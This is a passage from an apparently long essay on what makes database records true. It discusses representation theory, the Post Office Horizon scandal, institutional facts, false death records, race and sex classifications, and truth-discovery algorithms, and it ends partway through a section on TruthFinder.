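Wand and Wang also assumed that users can work out from the display what the system represents. In *Faithfulness in Practice*, Fossum and Kempton (2020) argue from observations in a Norwegian emergency care unit that this is too simple. They think that when a situation is complex, whether a system represents it faithfully depends partly on how staff interpret the data. For example, a nurse who knows why a colleague left a field blank may learn something from the record that a stranger would miss.

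### What researchers have tested

Most research has focused on another part of the theory, which covers the notations analysts use to describe a business before anyone builds the software. Wand and Weber compared a notation's symbols with Bunge's categories and looked for four defects: a category with no symbol, a symbol that stands for several categories, several symbols for one category, and a symbol that matches no category. The first, second and fourth resemble Wand and Wang's incomplete, ambiguous and meaningless states.

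*Information Systems as Representations*, a 2019 review by Recker, Indulska and colleagues, covered 365 papers on the theory. Its five authors, including Weber, had all worked on the theory for years. Only 73 of the papers contained empirical work, and 44 of those stated explicit predictions. The results supported 102 of the 183 predictions and went against 53, while most of the rest were partly supported or inconclusive.

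The reviewers concluded that the theory had been robust, which seems too favorable. Of the 132 hypotheses tested only with statistics, they counted 36 as refuted, which they defined as showing a statistically significant effect in the direction opposite to the prediction. If the theory had nothing to do with the outcomes, chance should produce such a result only a few times in a hundred. A rate of 27% suggests that the theory, or how researchers derived predictions from it, is badly wrong about something.

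Experiments by Andrew Burton-Jones and Peter Meso illustrate the better results. They compared diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software, that followed Wand and Weber's five conditions for dividing a system into parts with diagrams that broke them. One condition, for example, is that no part contain redundant variables. People understood the diagrams that followed the conditions better but didn't find them easier to use, and Burton-Jones and Meso later replicated both results. A separate meta-analysis of 12 laboratory experiments also found that following the theory made diagrams easier to understand. Of the 38 laboratory experiments in the review, 29 used only students, with an average of about 97 participants.

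Critics object that some experiments compare one diagram with another that contains less information, which makes the result obvious. Recker and colleagues reply that practitioners may not find it obvious which omissions matter. Their reply is reasonable, but such an experiment can't show that the theory's categories are better than some other way of adding the same information.

Another criticism is that matching symbols to Bunge's categories depends too much on personal judgement. In one study the review describes, Arvind Kiwelekar and Rushikesh Joshi examined 250 classes, the basic units of many computer programs, and wrote rules for assigning them to four of Bunge's categories. They automated the rules and applied them to two other programs. A human analyst agreed with the results 56% of the time for one program and 60% for the other. This is weak agreement for a method that its inventors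 hoped would reduce subjectivity, though the rules may have been at fault rather than the categories.

Critics also argue that Bunge's ontology suits physical things and can't describe even "a student attends a university", because students and universities exist by social convention. Defenders reply that an analyst can treat a student as a role that a person has, and a university as a system of people. This lets the analyst diagram the statement, but it doesn't explain which actions make someone a student. Systems that help create the facts they record are a harder case for any theory that treats a system as a picture of the world.

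The state-tracking model has received the least attention, although it bears most directly on whether records stay true. Recker and colleagues found four applications of it. Only one reported an experimental result, in which novice developers worked faster with a method that borrowed some of the model's ideas. This lack of evidence is a bigger problem for Wand and Weber's claim that people will find a more faithful system more useful. The four conditions depend less on experiments, because reasoning alone can show that late or disordered reports can produce false rows.

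### Two recent challenges

Haug (2024), in *Intrinsic data quality dimensions*, challenged some of Wand and Wang's assumptions and proposed six deficiencies in place of their four: inaccuracy, incorrectness, meaninglessness, incompleteness, absence and redundancy. His case study supported the additions. The two accounts differ most clearly on redundancy, since Wand and Wang deliberately allowed several system states to represent one real state. If codes 3 and 7 both mean "delivered", a reader can still identify the right state from either code.

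Wand and Wang could reply that redundancy does no harm until the copies disagree, and that they already cover this case with the example of a firm that stores the same exchange rate in several subsystems and updates only one, so users can infer different values. A redundant record need not be false, but Haug has good reason to count redundancy as a defect in data, because someone has to maintain every copy, and a report that counts only code 3 will omit the deliveries under code 7.

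In *Task-Fit Not World-Fit*, Mazur and Schoder (2026) made the more radical proposal that faithfulness helps only up to a point, after which some deliberate distortion makes a system more useful. They discuss systems that represent physical phenomena, where computing power may be limited and users have intuitions about how objects move. For example, a delivery app might show a van moving smoothly along a road even though the app receives its position only once every two minutes. The customer wants to know when to go to the door, and a van that jumped from street to street would be distracting. They stated five propositions and outlined ways to test them, but the idea doesn't yet have experimental support.

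The best reply is that people reuse data for tasks nobody planned. An insurer investigating a collision needs to know where the van was, and the smooth animation would mislead her. Lukyanenko (2025), in *What is Data Quality?*, argues on similar grounds against defining quality by what users need, because data would then be only as accurate as somebody requires, and that person might be wrong. His own definition doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since it refers to how appropriate people's decisions based on the data are. The shop can satisfy both sides by storing the reported positions and times and calculating the animation from them. Mazur and Schoder are probably right about many displays, but their argument gives little reason to distort the stored records.

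### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Sub-postmasters run local branches for Britain's Post Office, whose Horizon system, supplied by Fujitsu, kept the branch accounts. Horizon reported false losses, and many people went to prison as a result. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence that software faults had made false. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900.

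A software fault can make a system report a loss that never happened. Suppose a branch starts the day with £5,000 and takes £1,000 over the counter, but the software records the £1,000 twice and calculates that the branch should hold £7,000. The sub-postmaster counts £6,000, so the system reports a shortfall of £1,000. The claim "£1,000 is missing" would be true only if money that should be in the branch were somewhere else, but all of it is in the till.

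In Wand and Wang's terms, the system is in a meaningful but wrong state. An integrity constraint can't reject the record, because branches do sometimes lose money. Wand and Wang's model classifies the failure correctly but would not have helped much in finding it, because they assumed that programmers had implemented the design perfectly and attributed garbling mostly to human error.

The cash count checks the accounts against the money actually in the till, but it can show only that the two disagree. Either could be wrong, but the Post Office trusted the accounts and prosecuted sub-postmasters. Even if the sub-postmaster paid in £1,000 of her own to make the figures agree, it would still be false that she had lost any of the Post Office's money.

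The accounts could also change when nothing had happened in the branch. In a House of Lords debate in February 2026 (Hansard, *Committee (2nd Day)*, 2026), Lord Arbuthnot said that Fujitsu had an office whose work included altering sub-postmasters' balances. Lord Beamish described June Tooby, who had used an earlier Post Office system called Capture. She defended herself in court and explained why she thought the computer was wrong, but the judge dismissed the argument.

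### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it harder for defendants to win this argument. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

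Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that, in principle, a defendant needs little evidence to displace the presumption. The prosecution must then prove to the criminal standard that the document is reliable. The research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) points out that the sub-postmasters couldn't displace the presumption in practice. The evidence they needed was in the software and its fault records, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. A defendant could show a court her till and her own paperwork, but these were equally consistent with theft.

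The presumption also covers only whether the computer was working. A computer can work exactly as specified and still hold a false record, so a court that accepts the presumption still has to ask whether the money is missing.

Baroness Kidron told the Lords about another case, at the Princess of Wales Hospital, where prosecutors accused nurses of falsifying patient records because the computer didn't contain matching data. The trial collapsed when it emerged that the data had been removed during an engineer's visit. The prosecutors had made a closed-world assumption, treating a reading's absence from the computer as evidence that no nurse had taken it.

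There are practical reasons for some presumption that computers work correctly. Thimbleby notes in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that it speeds up litigation because courts don't need a technical examination of every system. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform. It proposed to cover material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. The distinction is sensible, but the ministry put breathalyser readouts in the second group even though a breathalyser calculates its result.

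In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. The justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but said that such a broad change could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because it would cover emails, medical records and driving-licence printouts. She saw a stronger case for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence. That seems the right place to start, since little or no other evidence then connects the record with the world.

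Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and returned in March with a redrafted version, which the Conservative Lord Keen supported, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The presumption was still in force then. Hansard also records that a peer complained, in a speech about changes to the Criminal Procedure Rules, that the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable would remain. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 on 8 May, according to UK Parliament, so a defendant's lawyer would need to check both the Act and the current rules for changes since the March debate.

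## Socially constructed categories and records that create facts

The amount of cash in a Post Office till does not depend on what the accounts show, but Ana's marriage to Ben is an institutional fact, which depends on people accepting certain rules. The row Married(Ana, Ben) can therefore seem to have no truthmaker outside people's minds. Some records also help create the statuses they describe.

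### Searle on institutional facts

The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known account of institutional facts in his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*. He held that these facts have the structure "X counts as Y in C", where X is the natural object, Y is its institutional description and C is the context (Smit and Buekens 2023). For example, an exchange of vows before a marriage officer (X) counts as a wedding (Y) under South African law (C). Tieffenbach points out that X and Y are the same thing under two descriptions, so the wedding is not a separate event from the exchange of vows.

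The vows gain a status and a function that depends on it. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle defines a status function as one that something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A high wall keeps people out because of its height. If it crumbles to a line of stones, the stones can still mark a border, but only if people on both sides treat them as one. Such statuses carry rights and duties. *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* gives the example of Swedish citizenship, which brings the right to vote in Swedish elections.

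In *Social Ontology* (2006), Searle is puzzled by how a fact can be objective yet exist only because people think it does. His example is that the paper in his hand is a twenty-dollar bill, and he would be mistaken if he believed otherwise. He resolves the puzzle by distinguishing whether something depends on minds for its existence from whether a claim about it is a matter of opinion, since the word "objective" is used for both.

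| | Not a matter of opinion | A matter of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Exists without minds | "Mount Everest has snow near its summit" | "Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mont Blanc" |
| Exists only because of minds | "Ana is married to Ben" | "Ana's wedding was more moving than Carla's" |

Marriage depends on minds, but an official can still investigate whether Ana is married to Ben and get the answer wrong. The objection that social categories have no truthmakers confuses the table's columns, which represent the categories, with its rows, which record particular cases. The truthmaker for Ana and Ben's row is their exchange of vows, together with the rules that make it count as a wedding and whatever makes it true that they haven't since divorced. The vows alone don't guarantee that Ana is married, because in a society without marriage the same words wouldn't have married her to anyone.

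It is also enough for people to accept the rules, without accepting each case. Searle imagines a banknote that falls through a crack in the floor of the mint. Nobody ever thinks of it as money, but it is still money because the rule covers every note the mint prints. Conversely, when an impostor went through a ceremony with Ben, everyone present thought that Ana was now married, but they were wrong by the rules they themselves accepted.

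Searle's account doesn't cover everything social. The philosopher Amie Thomasson pointed out that a country can be in recession before anybody has the concept of a recession. A recession therefore doesn't require anyone to accept a rule about recessions. Searle replied that recessions are consequences of other institutional facts, such as people's buying and selling. In either case, a claim about a recession has truthmakers, which economists try to measure.

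### Reports, evidence and entries that take effect

In *Intention* (1957) the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The two lists may contain the same words. But if both include butter and the basket contains margarine, the shopper should change the basket, whereas the detective should change his list. The detective has to make his words fit the world, while the shopper has to make the world fit his words, a difference that philosophers call direction of fit.

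Most database rows, like the detective's list, report facts that already exist. In South Africa, for example, registering a customary marriage reports an existing marriage, since the law provides that a couple's failure to register doesn't affect its validity. Registration also provides evidence, because a court will accept the certificate as proof unless someone gives good reason to doubt it. Reporting and proving are different roles, even when one document does both. A wedding photograph can be evidence of a marriage although it contains no statement, while a diary entry in which Ana's aunt mentions the wedding is a report that a pension fund would probably ignore.

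Other records create a status. In England, two people become civil partners once both have signed the civil partnership document, so the signatures don't report an earlier event. Suppose a fraudster forges Carla's signature on a transfer of her English house to Dev, who suspects nothing, and the Land Registry enters Dev as the owner. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, the entry itself gives Dev the legal title, even though the transfer was void. Carla can apply to have the register changed, and may get either the house or compensation, but until it is changed the row naming Dev as legal owner is true, unlike the row recording the impostor's marriage, which was false from the start.

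Searle calls acts like these declarations and says they have both directions of fit. A successful declaration changes the world to match its words by representing the world as changed. It needs the right authority and setting, so a trainee who types Dev's name into a test copy of the land register does not transfer ownership.

Declarations are consistent with the idea that a truth depends on the world and not the other way round, as long as we separate the act of entering a row from the proposition the row expresses. Entering the row gives Dev the title to the house under the law, and his having the title makes it true that he is the owner. The row may seem to make itself true, but the truth of the proposition doesn't make him the owner. A tax office's copy of the row is true for the same reason, although the copying did not create his title.

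Searle had written that money could take the form of a blip on a computer disk. Barry Smith, one of the three philosophers who proposed the word "truth-maker", objects in *The Construction of Social Reality*, a published exchange with Searle named after Searle's book, that the blip only represents money, and that Searle has confused a record with the thing it records. Searle conceded the point. This leaves a gap in his formula, because if the blip isn't the money in Ben's bank account, there may be no physical X that counts as the money. Searle later allowed that people can create a status, such as that of a company, without attaching it to any particular object.

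Smith later developed a theory of "document acts", the things people do by filling in, signing, stamping, registering or cancelling documents. Unlike speech, a signed document lasts, so it can keep a debt in existence after both parties have forgotten it, and people can transfer, divide and borrow against what it records. The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris made a stronger claim in *Documentality*, which he put as "object = inscribed act". He meant that a social object such as a marriage or a debt consists of an act between at least two people, recorded on paper, on a disk or in someone's memory.

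Ferraris is right that a promise which left no trace could hardly bind anyone. But including memory makes his formula too easy to satisfy, since almost everything people do together leaves a trace in somebody's memory. The formula also puts too little weight on who made the inscription, since a forged marriage entry is as well inscribed as a genuine one. Smith's theory seems more useful for databases because it covers what somebody did with the document and whether they had the authority to do it.

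Whether a record reports a fact or creates one affects how to correct mistakes. If a clerk enters a false report of a marriage, another clerk can correct it by editing the row. But if a land registrar enters the wrong owner, deleting the entry is a further legal act that takes property from someone, so the software should not offer deletion as a way to fix a typing error.

### Living people listed as dead

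A death record is a report, because listing someone as dead does not make them dead. A false record can still have large effects. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) collects reports of deaths from families, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Senator Hirono's office, it shares the files with federal agencies, banks and credit bureaus to prevent improper payments and identity fraud.

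In April 2025, Weissert and Hussein (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the Trump administration had moved to classify more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead to try to make them leave the country. In a later letter to the Senate, the Social Security Administration's inspector general put the number at 6,231 and quoted the agency's statement that it had added them to its death records at the direction of Leland Dudek, then acting commissioner (SSA OIG, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security had supplied the names and said that these people's permission to stay had ended, but AP's *What we know about the Social Security Administration* (2025) reported that they were in the country legally.

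The White House's stated reason was that removing the financial incentive to stay would encourage people to "self-deport". Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior SSA official, said in a sworn declaration released by Blumenthal and Warren (2026) that a bank immediately freezes the person's account and credit cards, benefits stop, and the person can't legally work.

The entries were false, and the scheme depended on banks taking them as true reports of deaths. A bank closes an account because it believes that the customer has died, so the entries can't be defended by saying that "deceased" in the agency's system means only "has the status deceased", which would make every such entry true by construction. If every recipient had understood the entry as "the government wants this person to leave", it would have been a request, and banks would have had to decide whether to obey it.

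The false entries also led people to act in ways that made other records true. Once a bank had frozen an account, the record "This account is frozen" was true, and it would have stayed true after someone corrected the death record, until the bank unfroze the account.

Immigrants wrongly recorded as dead could refute the entry by going to a Social Security Administration (SSA) office. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* cites a Washington Post report that nearly three dozen had done so by 18 April, and that the agency had reinstated them. Schofield alleged that officials had expected such visits. He said an official explained that people were expected either to leave the country or to come to an SSA office, from which staff would send them to be detained.

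In early June 2025 the agency removed the whole group from its death records. Later that month it added a different indicator for Social Security numbers whose holders do not have current immigration status. Unlike "deceased", this could be true of these people, depending on their legal position. The agency thus replaced an obviously false entry with one that a court could investigate, though the new entry can also cause trouble at a bank.

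Schofield also alleged that Homeland Security sent a second list, of 2.7 million people, in April 2025. He said that to his knowledge the Social Security Administration had not marked them as dead by the time he left in October. An agency spokesperson told the Daily Herald that it never added the list. FedScoop's *SSA hasn’t marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026) reports that the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress in June 2026 that the agency had not added living people to the file since he arrived. The agency made the 6,231 entries under his predecessor, so his answer is consistent with them.

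A court's declaration of death is more complicated because it can create a legal status but not a death. Donald Miller of Ohio disappeared in the 1980s, and a court declared him legally dead in 1994. When he appeared in court in 2013 to ask for a reversal, the judge refused because the law allowed only three years for one. "Miller is legally dead" remained true even though "Miller is dead" was false. A database with a single "deceased" column can't represent both facts.

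### Classifying people

Some philosophers have extended this kind of account from marriages and money to gender and race. Sally Haslanger proposed in 2000 that a woman is someone whom a society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that it takes as evidence of a female role in reproduction. She defined race in a parallel way. She wanted concepts that would help people fight injustice, not to report how they ordinarily use the words. Critics replied that a queen whom nobody subordinates is still a woman, and that the definition leaves out some transgender women. But her proposal shows that a constructed category can have truthmakers without anyone accepting a rule. If she is right, "Carla is a woman" is true because of how people treat Carla, even if they would all deny treating her that way.

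Haslanger also distinguished the concept that people officially use from the one that guides their practice. A school may define "late" as arriving after the bell, while its teachers mark pupils late only if they miss the register. Someone who reads the definition in the school's database will misunderstand the rows, even though the teachers apply their own rule perfectly.

The philosopher Ásta argues in *Categories We Live By* (2018) that other people confer social properties on us. To describe such a property, one has to say who confers it, by what act or attitude, in what context, and which underlying feature they are trying to track. Her model is a baseball umpire, who tries to track where the ball went but whose call decides whether the pitch was a strike, even if a camera later shows that the ball went wide. Similarly, an official who registers a baby's sex tries to track the baby's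 anatomy and confers a legal sex.

A constitutive record can be open to criticism without being false. If an umpire wrongly calls a strike, "that was a strike" is true in the game, but the umpire was still mistaken about where the ball went. A designer who wants to detect such mistakes should store the underlying measurement as well as the decision.

People, unlike quarks, may change when they learn how others classify them, which the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect. For example, as doctors diagnosed multiple personality more often in the 1970s and 1980s, patients came to show more personalities than earlier ones had, and doctors revised their description of the condition. A table of symptoms that was true of the first patients could therefore be false of later ones who had learned about it.

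*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, describes how apartheid South Africa classified people by race. The Population Registration Act of 1950 set up a register in which officials recorded everyone's race, and the entry helped determine where people could live, whom they could marry and which schools they could attend. The law defined a white person by appearance and by general acceptance as white, and these criteria could conflict. Officials and appeal boards used improvised tests, including whether a pencil stayed in a person's hair. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on people whose lives didn't fit their category, such as families whose members received different classifications.

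Sandra Laing was a dark-skinned child of two white parents. Officials reclassified her as Coloured in 1966, when she was ten. The government then changed the law to give more weight to descent, and she was legally white again the following year. Each entry was true as a statement of her legal classification, and its truthmaker was an official decision under the law in force. But the state presented the entries as reports of a natural fact about her, even though her ancestry and appearance hadn't changed. This seems a better objection to the register than saying that its categories weren't real, since they were real enough to have her removed from school.

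### The US multiracial count

A change in coding can also alter the apparent make-up of a country. The US census counted 9 million people, or 2.9% of the population, as belonging to two or more races in 2010, and 33.8 million, or 10.2%, in 2020. Starr and Pao (2024) argue in *The Multiracial Complication* that this "multiracial boom" was largely a statistical illusion.

The Census Bureau had changed two things. For the first time, it asked people who ticked "white" or "black" to write in their origins as well. It then used an algorithm to compare up to six of these origins with the boxes they had ticked:

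1. Someone ticks only "white" and writes "Argentina" as an origin.
2. The algorithm doesn't recognise Argentina as a white origin, and treats Latin American origins as "some other race".
3. It records the person as "white" and "some other race".
4. The published tables count that person as belonging to two races.

In the same way, a white person who wrote "South African" became both white and black. For some legal purposes, federal agencies count a person who is white and one minority race as part of that minority, so a white immigrant from Johannesburg could be included in the figures for black Americans.

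Starr and Pao's best evidence is that the multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 and over, and by less among younger groups. If more multiracial births or a change in how people saw themselves had caused the increase, it should have been largest among the young. They also compared the 2019 and 2021 results of the bureau's American Community Survey, a large yearly sample survey, from before and after it adopted the new methods. The number of Hispanic people recorded as white alone fell by about two thirds, and the number recorded as white and some other race rose about eightfold.

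The bureau hasn't published the data needed to determine exactly how much of the increase in the multiracial share came from the changed methods. The survey allows a rough estimate, because it still used the old methods in 2019, when it put the share at 3.4%. If the true share barely changed in the following year, the changed methods account for about 6.8 of the 7.3 percentage points of increase since 2010. This estimate could be wrong by a fair amount, since the survey and the census collect answers differently. It also doesn't separate the effect of the new question from that of the algorithm, because some people may have ticked more boxes when the form prompted them to think about their origins. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the bureau itself accepts that better question design, coding and processing account for a substantial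 share of the increase, along with demographic change.

Whether the recoded rows are false depends on what they mean. In 1994 the bureau stated that its race data reflected self-classification by the race with which people most closely identify. By that standard, the row for someone who ticked only "white" and had no other racial identity is false after recoding. If the row instead means "has reported at least one origin outside the bureau's list for the race ticked", it is true, but calling a rise in such rows an increase in multiracial identity is misleading. The bureau said its changes were meant to reflect the details of how people identify. That aim is reasonable for the write-in answers, but it does not justify overruling the boxes people ticked.

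### The federal standard for race and ethnicity

The conditions that make a federal race entry true have changed more than once. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories in its Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. For people of mixed background, the 1977 version told agencies to use the category that most closely reflected how a person's community recognised them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). In 1997 OMB made self-identification the preferred method. The same person's true entry could therefore have been "black" under the old rule and "white" under the new one.

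The latest version, OMB (2024), combines race and Hispanic ethnicity in one question and adds the category "Middle Eastern or North African", whose members agencies had previously counted as white. It also requires agencies to collect more detailed answers by default. It formally remains in force, but agencies have been slow to adopt it:

- OMB (2025) confirmed that the revisions "continue to be in effect" while extending the timetable. Agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to comply, six months later than the original deadline.
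- In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials were considering not using the revisions.
- OMB (2026) gave the main agencies until 28 March 2027 to submit their plans.
- In May 2026 the Census Bureau stopped its plans to revise the American Community Survey in 2027, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

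In September 2026 the bureau also proposed not to ask about race in the 2030 census. The proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), calls race an "immaterial" characteristic for a count that should be "colorblind". The bureau argues that a shorter form could encourage more people to respond, and that existing government records could provide some information. Civil rights advocates object that the government would then have more power to decide people's race for them. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 comments on the proposal.

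Contreras notes that the bureau hasn't said whether government records would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, a person's entry might combine an answer given under the 1997 standard, one given under the 2024 standard and a guess by a clerk. Agreement among the records would be some evidence of how the person identified when they filled in the forms, but weaker evidence of how they identify in 2030, because people change their answers from one census to the next.

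### What a sex or gender field records

Many databases have a column headed "sex" or "gender" with no definition. It might record any of the following:

| What the field records | What makes the entry "F" true |
|---|---|
| Biology | Physical traits that the definition specifies, often those observed at birth |
| Legal status | An official act, such as a birth registration or a certificate of gender recognition, under the law in force |
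| Self-description | The person's describing herself as female or as a woman when asked |
| Classification by others | The people around her taking her to be female or a woman |

For most people all four definitions give the same answer, so designers can leave the column undefined for years without noticing. They give different answers for a transgender woman who hasn't changed her legal status and whose colleagues treat her as a woman. "F" is false if the field records sex at birth or legal status, and true if it records self-description or how her colleagues classify her. A person's physical sex traits don't always match either, so even a biological definition has to specify which ones count.

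A field for self-described gender is also ambiguous. If it means that a person described herself as a woman on this form, her answer makes the entry true. If it means that she has that gender identity, her answer reports a separate fact and could be insincere or out of date. Designers who rely on self-identification for race have to choose between the same two meanings.

The US federal government changed its position in January 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to recognise only two sexes, based on "immutable biological classification", according to The Seattle Lesbian's *Supreme Court Upholds Birth-Sex Passport Policy* (2025). The State Department then required passports to show sex at birth and stopped issuing the non-binary marker "X". According to Bloomberg Government's *US Supreme Court Backs Trump on Passport Sex Designations*, passports have carried a sex marker since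 1976. From 1992, applicants who had had surgery could choose a marker that reflected their gender identity. The surgery requirement ended in 2010, and "X" became available in 2021.

A federal judge blocked the new policy in June 2025, but in November the Supreme Court allowed the government to enforce it while the case continued. In its order, quoted in California Insider's *Supreme Court Allows Trump's Policy Requiring Sex at Birth on Passports*, the Court compared showing sex at birth to showing country of birth and said that the government is "merely attesting to a historical fact". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. In her view, a passport is meant to reflect "the bearer's gender identity today" (The Washington Times, 2025). The challengers also argued that the policy was aimed at rejecting the identity of transgender Americans as a group (Michigan Public, 2025). The government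 argued that the judge's order forced it to contradict "scientific reality" when communicating with foreign governments.

The Court and Justice Jackson can both be right about whether a given entry is true, because they attach different propositions to the same letter. The marker can go out of date if it reports the holder's current identity, but not if it reports sex at birth. They disagree about what the passport should record and what the law permits the government to do to passport holders. A border officer who compares the marker with the traveller's appearance reads it in a third way.

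In the United Kingdom, the sociologist Alice Sullivan led a government-commissioned review of how public bodies collect data on sex and gender. Times Higher Education's *‘Widespread loss’ of sex data in gender question confusion* (2025) reports that the review recommended that questions about sex ask by default about sex at birth, with "male" and "female" as the possible answers, and that researchers also collect data on gender identity. The campaign group Sex Matters supports this approach, arguing that many public bodies had replaced sex with self-declared gender, or an undefined mixture of the two, in records that doctors and police officers need. The academics Jay Todd and Felicity Callard argue that the review implicitly promotes excluding transgender and gender-diverse people from research and data. The University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan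 Review recommendations* describes their paper as the first peer-reviewed academic response.

Ministers have left individual departments to consider the recommendations. In November 2025 a minister told Parliament that no harmonised standard for sex data existed (Parallel Parliament, *Office for National Statistics*, 2025). By March 2026 the government expected to publish one in the autumn (Parallel Parliament, *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*, 2026). In May the Government Statistical Service added an interim statement on next steps.

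British law also shows that "legal sex" may not be a single attribute. Under the Gender Recognition Act 2004, a person with a gender recognition certificate can get a new birth certificate showing the acquired sex. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 nevertheless means biological sex. The same person may therefore be legally female under one Act and not under the other, so a column for legal sex has to specify which Act it refers to. An updated official code on applying the Equality Act appeared in May 2026, subject to parliamentary scrutiny, according to Sky News' *Government publishes single-sex spaces guidance* (2026).

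Which of these things a government ought to record depends on what the information is for and how it affects people. The correspondence theory can't settle that choice, but it does rule out renaming an old column of self-described gender "sex at birth", or the reverse, because some of the rows would then be false even though no entry had changed.

### When the system changes what it describes

Recker, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2021) argue in *From Representation to Mediation* that the traditional picture of an information system is out of date, because systems now increasingly create, shape and govern reality as well as represent it. For example, people choose holidays from a website's recommendations and exercise when a watch prompts them to. The researchers examined 197 papers on conceptual modelling, the practice of describing part of the world before building a system for it. In 95%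 of the papers, the models represented only material and social things outside the computer. They propose that models should represent both the physical and the digital world and mediate between the two.

Designers do need to think about what a system will cause, but it is less clear that this requires a new account of truth. Suppose a taxi company's software enters the row Assigned(Dev, Carla) before any car has moved. The entry creates the assignment, just as clerks created titles by writing in paper land registers long before computers. It also serves as an instruction to Dev to fetch Carla, and Carla learns from it who is coming. If Dev drives home instead, the row is still true, because he is still the assigned driver. But he has disobeyed an instruction, and Carla's belief that he is on his way is false. The row is therefore related to the world in several ways, only some of which concern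 truth.

Feedback causes more trouble for people who audit records than for the definition of truth. Suppose a bank labels 100 borrowers "high risk", which it defines as a group in which at least 10 will default. At the ordinary interest rate, 5 of them would have defaulted. Because of the label, the bank charges them more, and 12 default. The label is true, and an auditor who compares it with what happened will find nothing wrong. To find the problem, she needs to ask how many would have defaulted at the ordinary rate. The bank's tables can't record that because it didn't happen, so she would have to compare these borrowers with similar ones who paid less.

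Feedback can also make a record false. If a navigation app shows a side street as clear, drivers who believe it may fill the street within ten minutes, making the claim false. Wand and Weber's conditions already require a system to report outside changes, and the app's designers can predict this one because they know how many drivers the app has just sent down the street.

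## Inferring truth from sources: trust models since 2001

People who build programs to collect statements from across the web often know almost nothing about the publishers. In 2001 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, was planning a "Semantic Web" of data that programs could read and combine. According to W3C's *Semantic Web Principles*, the Semantic Web's machinery "does not assert that all statements found on the Web are 'true'". Each application has to judge trustworthiness for itself, using the context in which a statement appears.

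The principle is sensible, since anyone can publish on the web and some applications can tolerate more errors than others. But it uses "trustworthiness" as a more pragmatic word for truth, and the two are different. A pension fund should require better evidence of Ana's marriage than a company that sends anniversary cards, but whether she is married doesn't depend on which of them asks.

In *Towards Content Trust of Web Resources*, Gil and Artz separated trust in a source from trust in a particular claim. A film critic's website, for example, may be reliable about directors but not about what films sell for. They listed 19 factors that affect whether people trust a claim, including the topic, the publisher's incentives and the age of the page. Agreement with other sources is another, and the easiest for a program to measure.

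Trust models have to estimate truth, because a source is reliable to the extent that its claims are true. If "reliable" meant only "usually agrees with other sources", the first website to correct a common mistake would become less reliable by doing so. Estimating truth is difficult because a program has access only to the claims, not to information about which ones are true.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

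Truth discovery methods try to get round this by estimating both things at once. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, give the general procedure:

1. Give each source a starting weight.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most support, counting sources by their weights.
3. Recalculate the weights, so that sources count for more if they gave the chosen answers.
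4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing much.

An example in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) shows why a trust model can do better than a vote. Suppose four people label the animals in two photographs. Ana labels the first animal a wolf, and Ben labels it a dog. Ana labels the second a lynx, while Ben, Carla and Dev label it a cat. A vote on the first photograph is a tie.

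In a simple method called Sums, a person's trust score is the sum of the scores of their answers, and an answer's score is the sum of its supporters' trust scores. If everyone starts with a trust score of 1, the scores develop as follows:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Carla and Dev, each | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| "Wolf" (Ana) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "Dog" (Ben) | 1 | 4 | 14 |
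| "Lynx" (Ana) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "Cat" (Ben, Carla and Dev) | 3 | 10 | 34 |

"Dog" now beats "wolf", because Ben agreed with two other people about a different photograph. That is a reasonable inference if people who recognise cats also tend to recognise dogs, and if the three of them didn't confer. (Carla scores lower than Ben only because she labelled one photograph, a flaw that other methods avoid by averaging.)

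### TruthFinder's formula

Fang, Sheng and colleagues (2017), in *From Appearance to Essence*, credit the first formulation of the problem to Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu, who published a method called TruthFinder in 2008. Its basic formula is:

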